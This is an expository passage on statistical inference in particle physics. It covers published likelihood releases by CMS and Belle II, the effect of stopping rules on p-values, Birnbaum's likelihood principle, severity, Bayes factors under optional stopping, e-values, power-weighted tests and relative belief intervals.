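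CMS decided in December 2023 to release the models for all its future analyses by default, according to the CMS Open Data Workshop's *The CMS Combine statistical analysis and combination software*. The first model it released was the one behind its 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, which has nearly 700 parameters, most of them nuisance parameters. The CMS Collaboration compares the usual summary of a measurement, a central value with an uncertainty, to the title of a book.

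ATLAS and CMS built their models with different software, which makes the models harder to combine. *HS3* (2026) describes a common format intended to solve this and cites 14 ATLAS publications that use it. In a test on one of them, a Higgs boson measurement, two independent programs read the same file and produced closely matching likelihood curves.

### Reusing Belle II's measurement of a rare decay

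Belle II, an experiment in Japan, has gone further with a rare decay of the B meson into a kaon and two neutrinos. The Standard Model predicts that about five in a million charged B mesons decay this way. Belle II measured about 23 in a million, which is 3.5 sigma above background alone and 2.7 sigma above the Standard Model prediction. Because neutrinos escape the detector unseen, the excess could come from new particles that also escape.

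Testing such an idea requires more than the measured rate, because the detector's efficiency depends on how the decay's energy is shared between the kaon and the unseen particles, and Belle II had assumed the sharing predicted by the Standard Model. In *A model-agnostic likelihood for the reinterpretation of the B⁺ → K⁺νν̄ measurement*, Abumusabh, Adachi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by releasing the likelihood, with its 231 nuisance parameters, and a table of simulated decays. The table divides the decays into 101 groups, nearly all of which cover equal ranges of the possible energy sharing, and shows how many decays from each group end up in each bin of the analysis. If a new theory predicts twice as many decays in one group, a theorist doubles that group's contribution to every bin. Adding up the groups gives the signal the new theory predicts, without another simulation of the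 detector.

Abumusabh and colleagues used the release to estimate the strength of three kinds of interaction that could produce the decay. They repeated the calculation with a shortcut that ignores the energy sharing, and with a different prior.

| Interaction | Standard Model value | 95% credible interval, uniform prior | Same prior, ignoring energy sharing | 95% credible interval, prior favouring large values |
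|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 6.6 | 1.9 to 16.2 | below 14.4 | 4.2 to 16.0 |
| Scalar | 0 | 0 to 15.4 | below 8.5 | 1.3 to 15.6 |
| Tensor | 0 | 0 to 11.2 | below 7.1 | 1.4 to 11.7 |

The shortcut would have excluded scalar interactions with strengths between 8.5 and 15.4, which the full calculation allows. The last column shows why readers need the likelihood as well as the intervals. Its scalar and tensor intervals exclude the Standard Model value of zero, largely because its prior is proportional to the strength and so gives almost no weight to values near zero. With the likelihood, readers can replace either prior with their own.

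Gärtner (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, used the same likelihood to test whether the B meson might instead decay into a kaon and a single unseen particle. The best fit is a particle with a mass of 2.1 GeV, with a significance of 3.0 sigma relative to the Standard Model. That figure comes from the same events as the original 2.7 sigma excess, so it is not independent evidence for a new particle. LHCb, another LHC experiment, has since adopted the method.

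## Stopping rules, error rates and the frequentist defence

Someone tosses a coin and gets five heads and then a tail. The p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair depends on when the person had planned to stop. If the plan was to toss six times, the results at least this extreme are five or six heads, with a probability of 7/64, or 0.11. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, the results at least this extreme are all runs with five or more heads before the tail, with a probability of 1/32, or 0.03. By the usual 0.05 threshold, the same six tosses are significant under the second plan but not the first.

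The likelihood function is the same under both plans. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, this sequence has probability θ⁵(1 − θ), which is 0.016 for a fair coin and 0.059 for a coin that lands heads three times in four. The tosses therefore favour that biased coin over a fair one by 3.8 to 1 under either plan.

The upper limit from a search also depends on the stopping rule. Suppose a detector has recorded five events. If the physicists fixed the length of the run in advance, the 95% upper limit on the mean count for a run of that length is 10.5. If they had instead planned to stop at the fifth event, and it arrived just as the fixed run would have ended, the limit is 9.2. The likelihood of a mean μ is proportional to μ⁵e^(−μ) in both cases.

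### The likelihood principle

Critics of p-values think a plan nobody had to act on should not change what six tosses show about a coin. They appeal to the likelihood principle, under which two experiments provide the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihood functions for it are proportional. Bayesians get this result from Bayes' theorem, because the data affect the posterior only through the likelihood. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists should accept it too, because it follows from two principles that many of them already held.

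1. Sufficiency: two outcomes of an experiment give the same evidence about a parameter if, once we know that one of the two occurred, the odds between them do not depend on the parameter.
2. Conditionality: if an irrelevant random event decides which of two experiments to perform, the result gives the same evidence as if the other experiment had never been an option.

David Cox gave an example in 1958 that makes conditionality attractive. If a laboratory assigns its precise and crude instruments at random, a physicist who gets the precise one should not quote an uncertainty averaged over both.

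In the proof, a separate fair coin toss chooses between the two plans. The outcome "six-toss plan, five heads" has probability ½ × 6θ⁵(1 − θ), since the tail could come in any of six places. The outcome "first-tail plan, five heads" has probability ½ × θ⁵(1 − θ). The first probability is six times the second for every θ, so by sufficiency the two outcomes give the same evidence. By conditionality, each outcome also gives the same evidence as it would if its plan had been the only one. Five heads and a tail therefore give the same evidence under either plan, so the p-values of 0.11 and 0.03 cannot both measure it.

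Mayo disputed Birnbaum's proof in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), arguing that the sufficiency step erases the record of which experiment took place, although conditionality relies on that record. Several statisticians replied under the shared title *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014). One reply calls the theorem logically sound and argues that Mayo confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with Cox's. Another also finds that Mayo misunderstood the proof, which does not make the evidence depend on an experiment nobody performed.

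Other critics accept the logic but narrow the premises. A further *Discussion* cites James Durbin's proposal to apply conditionality only to features that remain after the data are reduced to what is relevant under the sufficiency principle. In the coin example, this reduction merges the two outcomes and removes the choice of plan, so the proof fails. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that Birnbaum left out a necessary hypothesis, and that the corrected theorem is almost vacuous because it depends on a known flaw in the conditionality principle.

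Frequentists can accept Birnbaum's theorem and still use p-values, because anyone who lets p-values depend on the sampling plan already rejects Birnbaum's broad form of the conditionality principle. But the theorem means they have to explain why the plan should matter.

### Why the plan matters to a frequentist

Frequentists argue that an experimenter who chooses when to stop can manufacture significant results. For example, when there is no effect and the errors follow a bell curve, the experimenter could calculate a two-sided p-value after each new batch of data and stop as soon as it is below 0.05.

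| Number of batches | Chance of reaching p < 0.05 at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

An experimenter who can keep collecting data and testing it without limit is certain to reach significance eventually, even if there is no real effect. A reader who sees only the final data and a p-value calculated as if the sample size had been fixed in advance will badly underestimate how easily chance could have produced the result.

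The 5 sigma threshold gives much better protection. A team that checked its result continuously while its data grew a thousandfold would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of seeing a false 5 sigma excess, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if it looked only once.

Upper limits can also tempt experimenters to stop early. Biller and Oser imagine a one-kilogram detector with an expected background of nine events per year. It records only five events in the first year, which gives a 90% upper limit of 0.27 signal events per year. If the second year brings the expected nine events, the limit rises to 1.06 per year, so the team would publish a stricter limit by switching off the detector after the first year.

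Frequentist methods allow researchers to look at the data early. With five equally spaced looks, for instance, requiring p < 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%. But researchers have to plan the looks, and the error rate becomes hard to define if a run ends because the money ran out or because they liked the result.

Optional stopping can also undermine some Bayesian methods. With normally distributed errors and a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval matches the confidence interval, so an experimenter can keep sampling until it excludes zero, even when the true value is zero. The statistician Peter Armitage put this objection to Leonard Savage in a discussion published in 1962. A Bayesian can reply that a uniform prior assigns no probability to a value of exactly zero. Anyone who thinks there may be no effect should give zero its own prior probability and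 calculate a Bayes factor.

### Severity

Mayo builds the concern about stopping rules into a general account of evidence. Cousins (2020) quotes its central requirement in *Examples of statistical practice in elementary particle physics*. To support a claim, the data must agree with it, and the test must have had a high probability of giving a less favourable result if the claim were false. Sampling until p < 0.05 fails the second condition, because the test would probably have supported the claim of an effect even if there were none.

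In simple cases, severity can be calculated. Suppose a detector with an expected background of one event records one event. If the signal were four events or more, the detector would have recorded more than one event at least 96% of the time, so the claim that the signal is below four has a severity of 96%. The claim that it is below one has a severity of 59%. In this example, the severity of each claim equals the confidence level at which its bound would be the upper limit on the signal.

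Severity therefore has the same problem as limits from empty runs. An empty run gives the claim that the signal is below 0.5 events a severity of only 39% when there is no background, but 95% when the expected background is 2.5 events.

Severity is not meant to be a credence either. In the run with 130 coincidences, the claim that accidents were not the only source has a severity of 99.8%, even for a physicist who is almost sure that all 130 were accidents.

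Cousins suspects that particle physicists already guard against the errors that severity was designed to prevent. His example is a test of the Higgs boson's parity, which describes how a particle's quantum state changes under mirror reflection and can only be positive or negative. The Standard Model predicts positive parity. In 2013 CMS published a likelihood ratio of about 16 to 1 in favour of positive parity, and p-values of 0.0072 for negative parity and 0.7 for positive. Cousins thinks a severity analysis would use the same two p-values and reach the same conclusion.

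The pair of p-values can show that neither hypothesis fits the data, which the likelihood ratio alone does not. Cousins considers a result 5 sigma from one hypothesis and 7 sigma from the other. If both predict bell curves of the same width, the likelihood ratio favours the nearer hypothesis by about 160,000 to 1. But the result is so far from both that a physicist would suspect the model, the detector or the software.

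### Error rates as a common standard

A large collaboration also has a practical reason to report error rates. ATLAS and CMS each have thousands of members, who disagree about which new particles are plausible. Anyone can check a method's coverage by simulating the experiment many times, so the members do not need to agree on a prior first. Cousins reports that particle physicists routinely check coverage this way, even for methods with Bayesian origins. They leave personal priors out of their numerical results and discuss in the text whether a result is surprising.

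This practice does not require a rigid 95% threshold. In 2000 the CDF experiment published an early measurement of sin 2β, a quantity that would be zero if certain decays were the same for matter and antimatter. The result was 0.79, with an uncertainty of 0.42. CDF reported that zero lay at the edge of the 93% confidence interval, which is more informative than saying only that the 95% interval included zero.

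Disagreement about priors is a good reason to publish error rates. Likelihoods do not require an agreed prior either, however, so this disagreement is mainly an objection to Bayes factors for signals of unknown strength.

### Bayes factors and optional stopping

If a null hypothesis specifies the probability of every possible result and is true, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the experimenter keeps sampling. Bayesians can use this result to answer the charge that ignoring the stopping rule lets experimenters prove anything.

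- Consider every sequence of data at which the Bayes factor first reaches 20.
- Each of these sequences is at least 20 times as probable under the alternative hypothesis as under the null.
- No experiment can produce more than one of them, so their probabilities under the alternative add up to at most 1.
- Their probabilities under the null hypothesis therefore add up to at most 1/20.

The same reasoning applies to any other threshold. Suppose someone tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of bias by 1.5, and each tail halves it. If the coin is fair, the chance that the factor ever reaches 20 is between 3.3% and 5%.

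*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) explains that the stopping rule also has no effect on the posterior odds. If the rule depends only on the data seen so far, the probability of stopping given those data is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels from the odds. In 1963 Ward Edwards and his colleagues concluded that it is entirely proper to collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience".

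Hendriksen and colleagues show that this advice is too broad. If the null hypothesis has unknown parameters, the 1 in 20 bound holds only on average over the prior for those parameters. Suppose the background in a counting experiment is either 0.5, with 90% prior probability, or 1.5, and the alternative adds a signal of four events. Observing four events then gives a Bayes factor of 30. If there is no signal and the background is really 1.5, the Bayes factor reaches 20 in 6.6% of runs, even if the physicists look only once. The average over both backgrounds is 0.8%. Since almost every search has an uncertain background, particle physicists can seldom rely on the bound to hold for the true background. For some kinds of unknown parameter, such as the spread of normally distributed errors, the bound does hold whatever the true value, if the analyst uses a particular prior.

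Another failure comes from priors that depend on the sampling plan. Jeffreys's rule, a Bayesian method, violates the likelihood principle just as p-values do. It gives different priors for a coin tossed six times and a coin tossed until the first tail. After HHHHHT, someone who follows the rule should assign heads on the next toss a probability of 79% under the first plan and 85% under the second.

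De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that such default priors seldom express anybody's beliefs. For a fixed number of tosses, Jeffreys's prior makes a coin's probability of heads ten times as likely to be below 1% or above 99% as to be between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the probability is in the first range and loses a dollar if it is in the second. Most refused, although the prior makes the bet slightly favourable.

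A standard demonstration that optional stopping is harmless depends on the prior. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, half with no effect and half with effects drawn from the prior, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The stated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. When de Heide and Grünwald used default priors and fixed the true effect instead of drawing it from the prior, the odds often didn't match, and stopping early made the mismatch worse.

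### E-values

Some statisticians keep the guarantee on error rates but don't treat the result as a degree of belief. In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) develop the theory of the e-value, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 under every version of the null hypothesis. They compare it to the payout on a one-dollar ticket. If the null hypothesis is true, buyers can't expect to profit, so a payout of $20 is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. The limit on the average also means that, when the null hypothesis is true, the payout reaches $20 in at most 1 in 20 cases.

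A Bayes factor is an e-value if the null hypothesis is fully specified. If the null has unknown parameters, the Bayes factor usually has to be modified to become one. In the example with two possible backgrounds, the analyst can do this by dividing by the larger of the two probabilities that the null gives the observed count, instead of by their average. Four events then give an e-value of only 4.0, and it takes six events to exceed 20. Grünwald and colleagues prove that a more efficient method exists, which pairs any prior on the alternative with a matching prior on the null.

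E-values from successive experiments can be multiplied, even if physicists ran the second experiment only because the first looked promising. An e-value of 4 followed by one of 6 gives 24, and with a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. If the analyst updates the e-value correctly after each observation, this guarantee also holds when they stop in the middle of an experiment. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) points out that it holds even if the analyst does not know the stopping rule.

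Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also covers significance levels chosen after seeing the data. Someone who gets an e-value of 50 may announce a rejection at the 2% level without having chosen that level beforehand. If each false rejection counts as 1 divided by its announced level, the average over all experiments is guaranteed to be at most 1. Ordinary p-values have no such guarantee, because the average of 1/p is infinite when the null hypothesis is true.

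The drawback is that the test is stricter. Grünwald and colleagues give an example in which the errors and the prior both follow bell curves with standard deviation 1. An e-value of 20 then requires a result of 3.3 sigma after 100 observations and 3.9 sigma after 10,000, while an ordinary test at the 5% level requires 1.96 sigma. Weights chosen for a particular sample size can reduce the e-value requirement to about 2.7 sigma.

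The alternative's prior in an e-value need not describe anyone's beliefs. A poor choice makes the e-value grow slowly when there is an effect, but it does not cause more false alarms. Because the prior need not reflect beliefs, an e-value of 20 does not justify 95% credence in the effect.

### Choosing where a test has power

Ordinary frequentist tests also require a choice that resembles a prior. Neyman and Pearson proved that the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test when both hypotheses are fully specified. If the signal could have any strength, generally no single test is most powerful for every strength, so choosing a test means choosing which signals to detect most easily. Particle physicists usually compare the likelihood of each signal strength with that of the best-fitting strength, as in Feldman and Cousins's intervals.

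In *On Focusing Statistical Power for Searches and Measurements in Particle Physics*, Carzon, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) test each value against a weighted average of the alternatives. The physicist explicitly chooses the weights, concentrating them where the true value seems likely to be. The resulting statistic is a Bayes factor, but Carzon and colleagues use simulations to set its threshold so that the intervals keep their frequentist coverage.

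They tried this on simulated data for two analyses, a measurement of how often Higgs bosons decay into tau particles and a search for dark matter. The table gives the median length of the 68% intervals, in units of the signal strength.

| Simulated experiment | Usual test | Broad weights | Narrow weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs decay, at the Standard Model value | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Dark matter search, no signal | 5.99 | 4.68 | 3.89 |

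The proportional gains are smaller for 95% intervals than for 68% intervals. For the dark matter search, narrow weights shorten the median interval by 19% at the 95% level and by 35% at the 68% level.

Narrow weights work less well if they are centred away from the true value. When the dark matter signal had a strength of 10 but the weights were centred on zero, the median 68% lower bound was 2.08 with broad weights and 1.60 with narrow ones. Both still did better than the usual test, which gave a lower bound of zero. Carzon and colleagues warn that physicists must not use the data under analysis to choose the weights.

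The weights are mathematically a prior, and physicists could disagree about them for the same reasons. But badly chosen weights do less harm than a bad prior does in a posterior, because they lengthen the interval without reducing its coverage. A bad prior can produce a credible interval that has high posterior probability but excludes the true value.

### Relative belief

Evans and Zheng propose that physicists use error rates to design an experiment and a measure of evidence to interpret its result. Their measure is the relative belief ratio, the posterior of a value divided by its prior. This equals the probability of the data given that value, divided by the average of that probability over the prior. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the value, and one below 1 is evidence against it. They call the set of values with a ratio above 1 the plausible interval. They prefer this measure to Royall's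 likelihood ratios because its cut-off at 1 has a definite meaning, whereas Royall had to choose benchmarks for his.

For the coin, a uniform prior on θ gives HHHHHT an average probability of 1/42, compared with 1/64 if the coin is fair. The Bayes factor for a fair coin is therefore 42/64, or 0.66, which is mild evidence against fairness under either plan. The error rates do depend on the plan. A fair coin would produce evidence against fairness in 22% of six-toss experiments, but in only 6% of experiments that stop at the first tail.

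Evans and Zheng calculate two such rates, which they call biases, before collecting data. The bias against a hypothesis is the probability of failing to find evidence for it when it is true. The bias in favour is the probability of failing to find evidence against it when the truth differs from it by an amount that matters. Their example is a counting experiment with a known background of one event per run and an exponential prior that puts 95% of its probability on signals below 10 events per run.

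| Number of runs | Bias against "no signal" | Bias in favour of "no signal", if one event per run matters | Minimum coverage of the plausible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 68% | 70% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 16% | 90% |
| 100 | 1.1% | Below 0.1% | 97% |

Both biases shrink as the data grow, unlike the false-alarm rate of a test with a fixed threshold.

Evans and Zheng then simulate ten runs with a total of 57 events, which gives an estimated signal of 4.7 per run and a plausible interval of 3.33 to 6.34. They criticise the Feldman-Cousins interval, 3.50 to 5.13, for leaving out values that the data support better than some it includes. But the upper end of that interval appears to be a mistake. The standard error is √57/10, or about 0.76, so a 90% interval should be about 2.5 wide, not 1.6. Applying Feldman and Cousins's rule to 57 events with a total background of 10 gives about 3.5 to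 6.1.

With the corrected interval, the relative belief ratio is about 1.7 at both ends, so the supposed strong violation of the likelihood order disappears. The posterior probability inside the interval is about 91%, not the 70% that Evans and Zheng report. Their objection still holds near a physical boundary, as in the earlier example with a reading of 1.70. Their simulations comparing the two kinds of interval also need checking if they rely on the same calculation.

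The plausible interval also has a weakness: its length depends on the prior. For KARMEN's empty run, the interval always starts at zero and does not depend on the expected background. With a prior that puts 95% of its probability on signals below 5 events, the interval ends at 0.98 events. If the prior extends four times as far, it ends at 2.04. Widening the prior further lengthens the interval without limit, because it lowers the average likelihood that a signal's likelihood must exceed to be included. Evans and Zheng recommend checking whether the data conflict with the prior, but an empty run is compatible with a wide range of priors, so it cannot determine which one to use.
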